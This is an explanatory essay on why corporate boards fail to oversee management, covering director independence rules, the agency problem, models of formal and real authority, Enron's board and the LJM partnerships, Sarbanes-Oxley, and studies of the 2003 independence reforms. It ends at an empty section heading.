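# Why corporate boards fail to oversee management: independence, expertise and conflicts of interest, from Enron to frontier AI developers

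## What a board does and what makes a director independent

A board of directors holds the legal power to direct a company. Shareholders elect the directors, who choose the chief executive, set the chief executive's pay, approve the largest decisions and can dismiss the chief executive. Most directors of a large American company are independent, meaning that they are not employees and have no financial or family tie to the company that the relevant rule treats as disqualifying. American regulators, courts and stock exchanges have relied on independent directors to guard against bad management since the 1970s, and more heavily since the energy trader Enron collapsed in 2001. Yet boards full of independent directors have learned of serious trouble late, or have known about it and done little. The problem now also concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, two developers of the most capable AI systems,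 whose boards are responsible for protecting a public mission as well as investors.

### Who elects the board, and what it decides

Under the corporate code of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, a company's business "shall be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors". Older statutes lacked the words "under the direction of" and gave the board itself the job of managing. Many states changed the wording in the 1970s because, as *The Revolution in Corporate Governance, The Monitoring Board* (Dent, 1981) explains, boards of public companies had never done that job. Executives manage the company, while the board hires and pays the top executives and approves or rejects their major plans.

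Shareholders decide only a few matters, usually the election of directors, the choice of auditor, mergers and new issues of stock. A board committee proposes the candidates for director, usually with some input from management, and rival candidates are rare. The textbook chapter *Governance and Accountability* cites one critic's conclusion that shareholders' power to replace directors is largely a myth. Scattered ownership makes this worse. *Corporate Governance since the Managerial Capitalism Era* points out that in a company without a dominant shareholder, no single investor is likely to have the means to keep executives in line.

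Directors owe the company a fiduciary duty, the duty of a person who looks after something on behalf of others. In the plain terms of Saylor Academy's *The Board of Directors*, they must act in good faith, reasonably believe that they are serving the company's best interests, and take care, which includes asking questions and staying informed. Courts enforce the duty of care lightly. Under the business judgment rule, a judge will not second-guess a decision that informed directors made honestly and without a personal stake in it, even if it turned out badly. Dent judged the duty of care "almost totally ineffectual" in practice. (Delaware courts later developed an oversight duty, which concerns systems for reporting a company's central risks to the board.)

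Directors also have limited time for the job. Those at the largest multinationals spend about seventeen hours a month on it and get almost all their information secondhand, according to *Beyond the Board of Directors* (Alces, 2011). That is about 200 hours a year, roughly a tenth of a full-time job, but far more than directors once gave. Dent cites a survey from the late 1970s with a median of a little over 70 hours a year, including committee work and reading. The chief executive controlled the preparation of the reading material, which usually arrived too late for outside directors to digest before they had to act on it.

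### The agency problem

Adam Smith complained in 1776 that people who manage other people's money will not watch over it as carefully as they would their own. Economists now call this the agency problem. If a chief executive who owns 0.1 percent of a company's shares spends $10 million of its money on a needless new headquarters, he or she bears only $10,000 of the cost but has full use of the building.

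The standard account of how a board helps comes from *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983). Fama and Jensen divide a decision into four steps: proposing it (initiation), approving it (ratification), carrying it out (implementation), and measuring and rewarding the results (monitoring). The same people usually propose a decision and carry it out, so Fama and Jensen call these two steps "decision management" and the other two "decision control". They hypothesise that when the people who manage decisions do not bear most of the financial consequences, an organisation survives only if it separates management from control. For example, a chief executive may choose a rival to buy and negotiate the price, but someone else should approve the purchase and later assess it. Fama and Jensen find some form of board at the top of large corporations, large professional partnerships,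 mutual funds and nonprofits, and take this as support for their hypothesis.

The board they described would be unusual today. They expected its most influential members to be inside managers, because insiders know the business, and they wanted several top managers on it so that the board could hear each one's view of the others. Outside directors would settle disputes among the insiders and handle the matters where managers have the greatest conflicts of interest, such as executive pay and the search for a new chief executive.

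Fama and Jensen argue that concern for their reputation gives outside directors a reason to take on the chief executive, even when they have little money at stake. Most outside directors hold senior jobs elsewhere, and a board seat lets them show the job market that they are good at controlling decisions. If the company does so badly that a hostile bidder takes it over, their value in that market falls.

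The argument is weakest here, because a director can also build a reputation for being easy to work with, and the people who hand out board seats may prefer that reputation. Dent cites a survey in which more than 36 percent of industrial companies reported having "fired" directors. Fama and Jensen infer the incentive from the survival of the boards and do not measure how outside directors behave.

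### From the advisory board to the monitoring board

Myles Mace spent years doing field research in American companies for *Directors: Myth and Reality* (1971). He found that directors gave advice when the chief executive asked for it, imposed some slight discipline, and replaced the chief executive in a crisis. They did not set strategy or ask awkward questions, and their advice "very rarely" reversed a decision that management had already made. Dent attributes this to the structure of boards. Many directors were the chief executive's subordinates, who could hardly defy their boss. Many of the outsiders were the chief executive's friends or sold the company legal or banking services, and most ran companies of their own where they expected outside directors to keep quiet. In *Let sleeping directors lie*, Townsend wrote that in his own years on boards he had never heard a director make a suggestion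 at a meeting that produced any result.

*The Rise of Independent Directors in the United States, 1950-2005* (Gordon, 2007) describes the board of the 1950s as a circle of trusted advisers. The rationale was that a chief executive will not confide in people whose job is to hold him to account. But the advisers turned out to know very little about their companies. Penn Central's board approved more than $100 million in dividends in the two years before the railroad went bankrupt in 1970, while its cash position worsened and its debts grew. A few years later, about 400 companies admitted to bribes or illegal campaign contributions, on top of more than fifty that faced prosecution or action by the securities regulator. Senior officers had often known of the payments, but the outside directors had not.

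Melvin Eisenberg, a law professor, supplied the replacement in *The Structure of the Corporation* (1976). He contrasted the "received legal model" with the "real-world model", a distinction that Soderquist, in *Book Review*, thought essential to clear thinking about companies. Eisenberg considered proposals to make boards capable of managing, including full-time directors and boards with their own staff, and concluded that none was likely to work. He thought the one important job a part-time board could do was to monitor management, which meant questioning and checking it, setting its pay and dismissing it if necessary. To do that, directors had to be independent of the people they were checking. Within a few years, regulators, the corporate bar and even the main lobby of chief executives endorsed the idea. Dent, writing in 1981, was less impressed, because nobody had worked out in detail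 what a monitoring director must do or what would force boards to do it.

Independent directors then became steadily more common. Gordon estimates that they held about 20 percent of seats at large public companies in 1950 and 75 percent in 2005. He combined studies with different samples and definitions, and had to assume that the mix of outside directors was the same in the 1950s and 1960s as in 1970, which probably makes the early boards look more independent than they were. The direction of the change is not in doubt, since among 81 companies that survived the whole period, insiders' share of seats fell from 49 percent in 1950 to 16 percent in 2000.

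Managers had their own reasons to accept independent directors, who gave them some legal protection. Nearly a quarter of major American corporations received an unwanted takeover bid in the 1980s, and Delaware's courts were more willing to let a company fight one off if independent directors had studied the bid and approved the defence. In controversial transactions, the courts also came to reserve the lenient business judgment rule for boards that acted through independent directors.

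Gordon's own explanation is that, as disclosure rules improved, share prices came to reflect so much about a company that an outsider could judge its management by the price, without an insider's knowledge. This works for information investors can see, but the price doesn't reflect a hidden fraud or an unreported safety defect. Directors of a company without publicly traded shares have no such price to judge by.

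### The stock exchange's test

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE, 2026) requires most companies that list their shares on it to have a majority of independent directors. The committees that nominate directors, set executive pay and oversee the audit must consist entirely of them. A director counts as independent only if the board itself determines that he or she has "no material relationship" with the company. Certain ties then rule a director out whatever the board thinks:

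| Tie | What disqualifies a director | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | The director is or was an employee, or a close relative is or was an executive officer | Last three years |
| Payments | The director or a close relative received more than $120,000 from the company within twelve months, apart from board fees and pay for past service | Last three years |
| Auditor, present | The director works for the company's auditor, or a close relative is a partner there or works there on the company's audit | Now |
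| Auditor, past | The director or a close relative worked on the company's audit while at the audit firm | Last three years |
| Crossed pay committees | The director or a close relative is or was an executive officer of another firm while a present executive of this company sat on that firm's pay committee | Last three years |
| Business dealings | The director works for a firm, or a close relative is an executive officer of one, whose payments to or from the company exceed $1 million or 2 percent of that firm's revenue, whichever is greater | Any of the last three financial years |

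Close relatives are spouses, parents, children, siblings, the equivalent in-laws, and anyone else who shares the director's home, except domestic staff.

The thresholds allow a director with sizable ties to the company to qualify as independent. A director can work for a supplier with $10 billion in revenue that sells the company $190 million of goods a year, because the limit for that supplier is $200 million. A director's daughter can earn $200,000 as an engineer at the company, because a relative's wages count only if the relative is an executive officer. The board could still decide that either tie was material, but the director's own colleagues make that decision.

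The exchange also makes a large exemption for controlled companies, in which one person, group or company holds more than half of the votes for directors. These companies do not need a majority of independent directors, or independent committees for nominations and pay, but their audit committee must still be independent. The rules therefore require the least independence where a controlling shareholder, someone with enough votes to decide who sits on the board, can remove any director who objects.

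### What the test leaves out

A director who passes the independence tests is formally independent. Effective independence means being able and willing to oppose the chief executive or controlling shareholder when it matters, which is harder to write into a rule.

The table and NYSE's examples of material relationships, which include banking, charitable and family ties, leave out friendship. But friendship was one of the original complaints about outside directors. Roderick Hills, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, told the Senate in 1976 that they were too often the chief executive's old friends, who "would rather resign from the board than severely criticize" him. The table and examples also leave out gratitude. A co-opted director, one who joined the board after the current chief executive took office, may owe a well-paid and prestigious seat to the chief executive's favor.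 An independent nominating committee partly addresses this problem, but its members may owe their own seats to the chief executive too.

The listed ties are all between the director and the company, so they also don't cover a stake that a director and a chief executive own together in an unrelated start-up, however large. Some conflicts of interest (personal, financial or professional stakes that could pull a director's judgment away from their duty) come with being a director. Usha Rodrigues, a law professor cited in Corporate Board Member's *Is Board Independence Overrated?*, argues that independent directors are useful for blocking a chief executive's self-interested deals but do not represent shareholders well in a hostile takeover, in which the directors would lose their own seats.

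The rules set few requirements for what directors must know. Members of the audit committee must be able to read financial statements, or learn to within a reasonable time, and one of them must have accounting or financial expertise. No director has to know anything about what the company makes. The rules also set no minimum number of hours for directors to work. The exchange advises would-be audit committee members to consider their other commitments, and a board must explain itself if a member of its audit committee sits on the audit committees of more than three public companies.

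*Corporate Board Member* describes boards at companies bought by small investment funds, where the directors own shares, know the industry and sometimes fire the chief executive they picked. The magazine calls them the opposite of independent, but the exchange does not consider owning even a lot of stock enough by itself to disqualify a director from being independent. The account rests on one business school teacher's experience, so it can show only that such boards exist.

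### Formal and real authority

Knowledge and time matter so much because a board can have the right to decide without controlling the decision. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) make this distinction precise. Formal authority is the right to decide, while real authority is effective control over the decision and goes to whoever has the information. A board and its management are one of their examples.

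In their model the board can choose among several projects, at least one of them disastrous, and cannot tell them apart without investigating. Management investigates and learns which is which with probability *e*. The board makes its own inquiries and succeeds with probability *E*. If the board is informed, it picks its favourite project, worth *B* to the company. If only management is informed, management recommends its own favourite, which is worth on average a fraction α of *B*, where α measures how closely the two sides' interests agree. The board's expected gain, before subtracting the cost of its inquiries, is

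*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

An uninformed board rightly approves management's recommendation, because the recommendation has some value and choosing without information might be disastrous. Management therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, although the board could legally overrule it every time.

Suppose a director receives a 400-page file on a proposed acquisition two days before the vote. Reading it at two minutes a page would take more than thirteen hours, most of the time a typical director gives the company in a month. To use invented numbers, suppose the board would have a 60 percent chance of understanding the deal with three weeks' notice and someone to call with questions, but a 10 percent chance with two days' notice. If management is informed 90 percent of the time, α is one half and *B* is 100, the late file raises the chance that management in effect makes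 the decision from 36 to 81 percent and cuts the board's expected gain from 78 to 50.5, even though the director is as independent as before. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that shift real authority downward, and remark that directors who wait for the documents before getting involved are usually forced to rubber-stamp the annual report.

A board could insist on more time or investigate for itself, but in Aghion and Tirole's model, investigating gives managers less reason to develop good proposals, because they expect the board to overrule them. They may also tell the board less. Aghion and Tirole find that when the two sides' interests differ enough, a subordinate can do better by withholding information from a superior who has the right to decide, because she may use it against him. The board Fama and Jensen described included several senior managers who could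 contradict one another. But by 2004, in a survey of large companies that Gordon cites, 91 percent of boards had two insiders or fewer.

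## Enron: a board that was independent on paper

Enron, a Houston pipeline company that had moved into trading energy contracts, was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it filed for bankruptcy on December 2, 2001. Two inquiries examined its directors' part in the collapse. In February, Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002) delivered the first, *Report of Investigation*, which the board had commissioned. In July, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations released the second, *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), after subpoenaing over a million pages and interviewing thirteen past and present directors.

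Two members of the first inquiry had conflicts of interest. Herbert Winokur had chaired the board's finance committee during the events under investigation, so he took no part in judging the board. Enron had pledged $250,000 to the law school where William Powers was dean. Powers and Raymond Troubh, who had both joined the board after the scandal broke, still concluded that the board had failed in its oversight.

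### The directors

Thirteen of the fifteen directors in 2001 were outsiders. The other two were Kenneth Lay, the chairman, and Jeffrey Skilling, the president. Lay was also chief executive for most of the period, and Skilling for six months in 2001. Robert Jaedicke, who chaired the audit committee for more than ten years, was a former accounting professor and dean of Stanford's business school. Lord Wakeham, another member, was a chartered accountant. The subcommittee credited the directors with considerable expertise in accounting, derivatives and structured finance, and thought only one member of the audit committee had limited familiarity with complex accounting.

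Enron's directors spent little time on the company. The board held five regular meetings a year, and the full board and each committee usually met for one to two hours. Directors spent between two hours and two days preparing. Outside meetings, they rarely spoke to one another or to the auditor, and they did not routinely meet without management. They could recall only two times in many years that anyone had voted against a proposal. Enron valued each director's pay for 2000 at about $350,000, more than twice the average at the 200 largest American companies.

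### How the finance chief came to trade with his own company

Enron's trading business depended on a good credit rating, so management moved assets into separate entities to keep reported debt low and earnings smooth. Under the accounting rules of the time, a company could leave such an entity off its books if an independent owner controlled it and put up at least 3 percent of its assets, with that money at risk throughout. Willing outsiders were hard to find, so Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer, offered to raise the money through the LJM partnerships, which he would manage and partly own.

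Enron's code of conduct barred employees from profiting from a firm that did business with Enron, unless the chief executive found that the arrangement would not harm Enron. Lay made that finding and asked the board to ratify it. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had said it would accept the arrangement only if the board approved it. Benjamin Neuhausen, who worked on professional standards at Andersen, had written in May 1999 that the idea was "terrible from a business point of view" and wondered why any director "in his or her right mind" would approve it. David Duncan, who led the Enron audit, replied that he agreed and that the plan would have to go to the board. Andersen was therefore relying on the directors to judge the conflict, but several directors later told Powers and colleagues that they had relied on Andersen to review the deals.

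The directors received the first proposal by fax and approved it three days later, on June 28, 1999, in a one-hour telephone meeting. The same meeting covered a stock split, a new corporate jet and a Middle Eastern power plant. The finance committee had not seen the proposal, contrary to the board's usual practice.

The partnership's first deal was meant to protect the value of Enron's shares in Rhythms NetConnections, an internet company. Enron had paid $10 million for the shares, which were now worth about $300 million. A company normally hedges an investment by paying an outsider to bear the loss if its value falls. Enron instead gave its own shares to an entity set up through LJM, and the entity promised to pay Enron if the Rhythms shares fell. The money would have come mainly from those Enron shares, so Enron was largely insuring itself. Management told the board that the protection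 would cost nothing and that the partnership would also pay Enron $50 million.

In October 1999 the board approved a second waiver, for LJM2, a much larger fund that would buy assets Enron wanted to sell. Merrill Lynch released the offering document to investors the next day. No director recalled reading it, although Robert Belfer received a copy in the mail and threw it away. The document named two of Fastow's subordinates, neither of whom had a waiver, as fellow managers, and advertised Fastow's access to inside information about Enron's assets. A year later the board approved a third waiver, for a fund that never started.

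Enron repeated the Rhythms idea on a larger scale in 2000, with four entities called the Raptors. The finance committee's presentation listed "accounting scrutiny" as the first risk, and the corporate secretary noted at the meeting that the structure "does not transfer economic risk". The Raptors supplied $532 million of the $650 million in pre-tax earnings that Enron reported for the second half of that year. Then the value of Enron's investments and its share price fell together, and the Raptors could not pay. In October 2001 Enron announced a $544 million charge and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity, and it was bankrupt within seven weeks.

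### Why the safeguards failed

The board knew about Fastow's conflict of interest and thought controls could contain it. For the Rhythms deal, it required Lay or Skilling to represent Enron if the terms changed. The terms did change, but Powers and colleagues found no evidence that either man had approved or heard about the changes.

Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, and its chief risk officer, Richard Buy, had to approve every transaction with LJM2. Causey mainly checked that the right people had signed, and Buy mainly looked at Enron's risk. Neither judged whether a deal as a whole was fair to Enron, and some deals never reached them. Enron bought back five of the seven assets it sold to the partnerships in late 1999, and the partnerships made money on every sale, even when the asset seemed to have lost value.

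The audit committee was supposed to review the previous year's transactions every February. In 2000 its members received a single sheet that listed eight of the ten deals and described each in ten words or fewer. They spent at most half an hour on it and never asked for the approval forms, which were typically a few pages long.

In October 2000, Fastow told the finance committee that Skilling was also approving every deal. Skilling later testified that nobody had required him to, and his signature is missing from many of the forms. The committee added a quarterly review but carried it out only once. When no report arrived in May 2001, Winokur, the committee's chairman, assumed that there had been no deals. In August he learned that Fastow had sold his stake, and he considered the matter closed. The buyer was Michael Kopper, who had worked under Fastow until then, but no director asked who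 had bought the stake.

Enron also broke its rule that nobody negotiating for the company should report to Fastow, in at least thirteen transactions. Its treasurer, Jeffrey McMahon, told Powers's committee that he had complained to Skilling in March 2000 about having to negotiate against Fastow, his own boss. Skilling remembered the conversation as being about McMahon's pay, and neither man went to the board.

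The finance committee also asked for a review of what Fastow was earning from the partnerships. Charles LeMaistre, who chaired the compensation committee, asked Enron's pay officer for the outside income of all the top executives. He did not name Fastow, to avoid starting gossip. When she did not provide the figures, he asked once more and then stopped asking. A year later, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported on the partnerships, LeMaistre and another director telephoned Fastow, who said he had made $45 million. LeMaistre wrote "incredible" in the margin of his notes, and the board put Fastow on leave the next day.

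Carrying out the controls better would have caught some of this, but probably not the Raptors. Powers and colleagues point out that the controls were designed to get Enron a fair price, but it was unclear whether the Raptors involved any real purchase or sale. Their main criticism is that the board should not have approved a conflict that needed so many controls.

### Payments to directors

The subcommittee found financial ties between Enron and most of the outside directors. The last column of the table applies the New York Stock Exchange's current limits to each tie.

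| Director | Tie to Enron | Under today's fixed limits |
|---|---|---|
| John Urquhart | $493,914 in consulting fees in 2000 | Fails, because the fees exceed $120,000 in a year |
| Lord Wakeham | $72,000 in consulting fees in 2000 | Passes, but could not sit on the audit committee |
| Herbert Winokur | Sat on the board of a supplier that sold Enron between $370,294 and $1,035,000 of goods and services a year, 1997–2000 | Passes, because a seat on a supplier's board is not employment |
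| Charles LeMaistre and John Mendelsohn | Nearly $600,000 over five years from Enron and Lay, and a $1.5 million pledge in 1993, to a cancer centre that each man led at some point | Passes, because the recent gifts are below $1 million a year |
| Wendy Gramm | More than $50,000 since 1996 from Enron and Lay's foundation to her employer, a university research centre, and its parent university | Passes |
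| Robert Belfer | Hedging contracts worth tens of millions of dollars with an oil company he ran | Unclear, because it depends on how much one company paid the other each year |
| Charls Walker (left in 1999) | More than $70,000 in 1993–94 to firms he partly owned, and up to $50,000 a year to a lobbying group he chaired | Passes |

The board could still find a tie material even if it passed the fixed limits. No fixed limit covers another of Gramm's links to Enron. According to Time's *Enron's Board Games*, as a federal regulator she promoted an exemption that benefited the company, and she joined its board months later, in 1993.

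Charles Elson, a corporate governance expert who testified to the subcommittee, argued that a director who takes consulting fees becomes part of the management team and may fear losing the fees by objecting too strongly. That is plausible, but it can't be confirmed from the votes, because directors with and without ties voted the same way.

### What the directors knew

All thirteen directors interviewed rejected the finding that they had failed. John Duncan, the former chair of the executive committee (not the auditor of the same surname), testified that management and Andersen had known about the problems and not told the board. Winokur said that directors have a "part-time job" and cannot fix what others conceal from them.

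The directors had a case that they had been misled and kept uninformed. Fastow told the finance committee in May 2000 that LJM2's expected return was about 18 percent, and five months later he told his own investors it was 51 percent. Nobody told the directors in early 2001 that two of the Raptors owed Enron $175 million more than they could pay, or that the shortfall had grown to about $500 million by March. On February 5, 2001, Andersen's partners met to discuss their worries about LJM. A week later, two of them attended a meeting of Enron's audit committee and reported no material weaknesses. Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for consulting.

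The subcommittee replied that the directors had seen more than a dozen warning signs. In February 1999, Andersen gave the audit committee a one-page sheet that rated aspects of Enron's accounting as high risk. The finance committee learned in October 2000 that $27 billion of Enron's $60 billion in assets was off its books, and in April 2001 that 64 percent of Enron's investments were "troubled" or performing below expectations. In a presentation that credited LJM2 with bringing Enron $2 billion in six months, Fastow said that he spent three hours a week on LJM, and nobody asked how both could be true.

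According to a lawyer for one of Andersen's partners, the auditors also told the committee in February 1999 that some practices were "at the edge". Jaedicke recalled hearing that the transactions were complex, but said that Andersen usually expressed comfort with them. The sheet is better evidence than Andersen's account of the conversation, because Andersen had an obvious interest in showing that it had given a warning. A list of warning signs drawn up after a bankruptcy makes them look more obvious than they were. But the problem with the LJM waiver was visible at the time, since Neuhausen saw it before the board voted.

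Powers and colleagues reasonably blame Enron's board for not demanding more information and not probing what it had, but not for failing to act on what others hid from it.

### Silence in the boardroom

One possible reason nobody objected is pluralistic ignorance, in which members of a group misjudge what the others privately think. The social psychologist Floyd Allport introduced the idea about a century ago, according to *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023). Each director may have doubts, see that nobody else is voicing any, and conclude that the others are satisfied. The Stanford Social Innovation Review describes a Denver health charity whose board spent months planning an illegal needle exchange that almost every member privately opposed. When one member finally said so, several others quickly agreed.

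Westphal and Bednar (2005), in *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence*, tested the idea by surveying outside directors at more than 200 medium-sized American public companies. When a company was doing badly, its outside directors tended to underestimate how many colleagues shared their concerns about its strategy. This made them less likely to speak up and the board less likely to change course. The effect was stronger where directors differed in gender, education and professional background and had few friendships with one another, which is surprising because people usually blame silence on groups that are too close.

 

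Enron fits the pattern in some ways. Its directors had little contact between meetings and came from universities, medicine, government and the oil business, and Westphal and Bednar found the most misjudgement on boards with that sort of mixture. But their study concerns companies that were visibly struggling, and until 2001 Enron seemed to be thriving. The explanation also requires that directors had private doubts, and few of Enron's admitted to any. Only one told the subcommittee he had been concerned about the share of assets off the books, and only Wakeham said he had worried that Andersen was too close to management. Directors facing lawsuits had good reason not to admit that they had kept doubts to themselves, so their denials are weak evidence. Still, they may simply have trusted Lay and his team, which would explain their silence at least as well.

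### The rules that followed

The Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal* describes congressional inquiries into Enron's tax shelters, its regulators and the Wall Street analysts who followed it. Reform was well under way when the subcommittee published its findings on July 8, 2002. The House had passed a bill in April, and the New York Stock Exchange had proposed stricter independence rules in early June. Later that month the telephone company WorldCom disclosed that it had misreported $3.8 billion in expenses, which overcame most of the resistance to a tougher Senate bill. President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on July 30.

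The Act requires a listed company's audit committee to consist of independent directors, who may not take consulting fees from the company, and makes the committee responsible for hiring and overseeing the auditor. It bars auditors from doing internal audits and many kinds of consulting for the companies they audit. It also bans most company loans to directors and executives. Lay had drawn more than $77 million in one year from a credit line at Enron and repaid it in Enron shares, which let him delay reporting what amounted to stock sales.

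The exchange's new rules, which the Securities and Exchange Commission approved in November 2003, required boards to have a majority of independent directors and to hold regular meetings without management. Such meetings remove one obstacle to candour, but Malenko notes that even completely independent directors may be reluctant to disagree with the prevailing view.

Some of these changes would have made a difference at Enron. Andersen could not have audited work that it had helped to design, and Wakeham would have had to choose between his fees and his seat on the audit committee. Enron's board already largely fit other rules, since a large majority of its members were outsiders and an accounting professor chaired the audit committee. The reforms also did not forbid waivers like Fastow's. The exchange's rules require the board or one of its committees to approve any waiver of the code of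 conduct for an executive, and require the company to disclose it promptly. Enron's board had approved all three of Fastow's waivers, and the company's public filings had mentioned the partnerships, though in terms that Powers and colleagues called "obtuse".

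## The US independence rules of 2003: did more independent boards do better?

The exchanges' new rules changed many boards within a few years. In the data for a draft of *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2007), the share of listed American companies with a majority of independent directors rose from about 76 percent in 2000 to 94 percent in 2005. Economists had compared companies with more and less independent boards for years without agreeing on whether independence helped. The rules let them study companies that had to change their boards.

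### Dismissals and profits before the reforms

Boards with more outsiders seemed more willing to dismiss a failing chief executive. Weisbach (1988), in *Outside directors and CEO turnover*, compared boards in which outsiders held more than 60 percent of the seats with boards in which they held less than 40 percent. He counted directors as outsiders only if they neither worked for the company nor had extensive dealings with it or its senior managers. According to a summary in Guo and Masulis (2019), *Board Structure and Monitoring*, chief executives' departures were more closely tied to poor results when outsiders dominated the board.

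The evidence on profits was less encouraging. Bhagat and Black (1998), in *The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance*, studied large American companies over long periods. They scored each board by subtracting the share of insiders from the share of independent directors, and found that companies with higher scores did no better than the rest. Companies with low profits tended to make their boards more independent, but Bhagat and Black found no evidence that this improved their performance.

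The two findings are compatible. Dismissing the chief executive is one of the few decisions a board makes itself, while profits also depend on customers, rivals and luck, which can hide a board's influence. But neither finding shows what independence causes. Guo and Masulis point out that directors who care about their reputations may choose to join boards that already watch management closely. Insiders may also judge a chief executive by things they see at work that investors don't. Their decisions would then follow the share price less closely, even if they were sound.

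### Why a simple comparison misleads

Bhagat and Black's unprofitable companies illustrate endogeneity. A company's performance, or its chief executive's power, shapes its board, so a simple correlation between board independence and performance can mislead. Suppose two companies, one healthy and one troubled, both start with independent directors in half their board seats, and each increase of ten percentage points in that share raises a company's return on assets by half a percentage point. The troubled company, under pressure from its investors, adds many more independent directors than the healthy one.

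| Company | Independent share before | Return before | Independent share after | Return after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 50% | 12% | 60% | 12.5% |
| Troubled | 50% | 4% | 80% | 5.5% |

Both companies gain. But a researcher who compares them afterwards finds that the company with the more independent board has a return seven points lower, even though the 20-point difference in board independence raises the return by one point.

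Following each company over time gives the right answer here only because nothing else changed. If a shrinking market had lowered the troubled company's return by three points over the same period, the return would have ended at 2.5 percent, and the new directors would seem to have done harm.

*The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008) describes a second way that correlations can mislead. Suppose two companies face different problems and each has the board size that suits it best. If the one with the larger board performs worse, comparing the two suggests that it should shrink its board, but doing so would make it perform worse still. Adams and colleagues conclude that a structure that looks poor may be the right answer to a hard problem, since competition puts pressure on companies to correct known mistakes. This is a good reason to be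 careful with correlations, but a weaker defence of the boards themselves, because it assumes that the people who can change a board want to improve it.

### How chief executives shape their boards

Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, built a model in which the chief executive's past success determines how independent the board is. The board learns about the chief executive's ability from the company's results, and it can also make the effort to investigate. A more independent board is more willing to make that effort.

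A board that investigates its chief executives is more willing to replace one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the board has watched its chief executive for years and thinks he is worth either 9 or 11 to the company, with equal odds. A newcomer is harder to judge and could be worth 5 or 15, also with equal odds. Both are worth 10 on average, so a board that never investigates has no reason to switch. Now suppose the board will investigate whomever it employs and replace anyone who turns out badly with another candidate worth 10 on average. It can then expect 10.5 from keeping the present chief executive and 12.5 from hiring the newcomer. The newcomer is the better choice because the board can keep one who proves to be worth 15 and replace one who proves to be worth 5.

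The chief executive would prefer a board that investigates less. In the model, he and the existing directors bargain, openly or tacitly, over who fills vacancies. His bargaining power depends on how able he seems compared with possible successors. A chief executive with an excellent record is hard to replace and can get friendlier directors, while one with a poor record has to accept more independent ones. Companies that have done well will therefore often have weak boards, even though the weak boards didn't cause their success.

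Directors who are neither foolish nor corrupt can give up some independence to keep a chief executive they have reason to value. But the chief executive's record may owe a lot to luck or false accounts, and by the time that becomes apparent, the board is less inclined to check. Enron's reported profits made its managers seem much more able than they were.

A second model concerns how much the chief executive tells the board. Directors advise management as well as monitor it, and many see advising as the larger part of the job. In a survey that Adams and colleagues cite, which included few Americans, 75 percent of directors said they set strategy and overall direction, and 45 percent said they oversaw top management. Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, argue that the two roles conflict. A chief executive who tells the board more gets better advice, but also gives it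 more information to judge him by. Since an independent board monitors him more closely, he may tell it less. Shareholders can therefore be better off with a board that is friendly to management.

Suppose a strict board deals with 80 percent of the problems it hears about and a friendly board with 50 percent. If the chief executive tells the strict board about half of the company's problems and the friendly board about 90 percent, the strict board deals with 40 of every 100 problems and the friendly board with 45.

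These figures, which are also invented, show that the argument depends on how much more candid managers are with a friendly board. A chief executive who wants advice on a difficult market may be much more candid. Managers with something to hide probably will not be, and Enron's directors were not told about the Raptors' losses even though they were deferential. The argument also assumes that the chief executive controls what the board hears, so it is weaker for directors who have other sources.

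### When outsiders can learn about the company

The reforms of 2002 and 2003 created a natural experiment for testing these ideas, because they forced some boards to change for reasons unrelated to their performance. Some companies already had the independent audit committees and majority-independent boards that the new rules required. Others had to add independent directors, regardless of how well they were doing or how strong their chief executives were.

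In *When are outside directors effective?* (2010), Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas used the 2003 rules to test whether the effect of independent directors depends on how hard it is for outsiders to learn about a company. They measured this difficulty by how many stock analysts followed the company, how accurate the analysts' profit forecasts were, and how widely the forecasts disagreed. A company that analysts find hard to understand will probably be hard for an outside director to understand too. The study found that adding outside directors improved performance where information was easy to get and worsened it where information was hard to get.

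These figures come from the 2007 draft and may differ from the final ones. The draft covers 2,897 companies between 1996 and 2005. In 2000, 36 percent of them did not have the audit committee that the law would soon require. Being in that group added about 11 percentage points to the share of independent directors on a company's board by 2005. Duchin and colleagues used only this predicted change, rather than the actual change in each company's board, to explain how the company's performance changed over the same years.

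On average, they found no clear effect on performance, because two large effects in opposite directions largely offset each other. The table shows their estimates for a ten-percentage-point rise in the share of independent directors, which is one more independent director on a board of ten.

| Outcome, 2000–2005 | Company easy to learn about | Company hard to learn about |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | 2.9 points higher | 3.9 points lower |
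| Tobin's Q (roughly, market value relative to the book value of assets) | 19 percent higher | 31 percent lower |
| Shareholders' return | 88 percent higher | 69 percent lower |

These numbers are too large to take literally. The average return on assets in the sample was about 15 percent, and it is hard to believe that one director in ten could add almost three points to that, let alone raise shareholders' returns by 88 percent. When Duchin and colleagues ignored the new rules and related changes in boards to changes in performance, the gain in return on assets at easily understood companies was about a sixth as large. They take the difference as a sign that endogeneity had hidden the effect in earlier work, but it could also mean that their method exaggerates the effect.

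The draft's main equation also lacks a separate term for how hard a company is to learn about. If companies that were hard to learn about did badly in those years for other reasons, the estimated effect of their new directors could reflect those reasons instead. Still, the pattern is fairly consistent. Duchin and colleagues combined three measures of information with three of performance. In all nine combinations, independent directors did worse where information was harder to get, and eight of the nine results were statistically significant.

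The result also fits Aghion and Tirole's account of formal and real authority. Replacing an insider who knew what was going on with a director who cannot find out may leave the board worse off.

Companies seem to have taken this into account only slightly when they chose their own boards. In 1996 the share of independent directors was about seven percentage points lower at companies that were hard to learn about than at easy ones. By 2005 the gap had shrunk to two points, as the rules pushed both groups towards the same kind of board.

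### Directors who changed only their label

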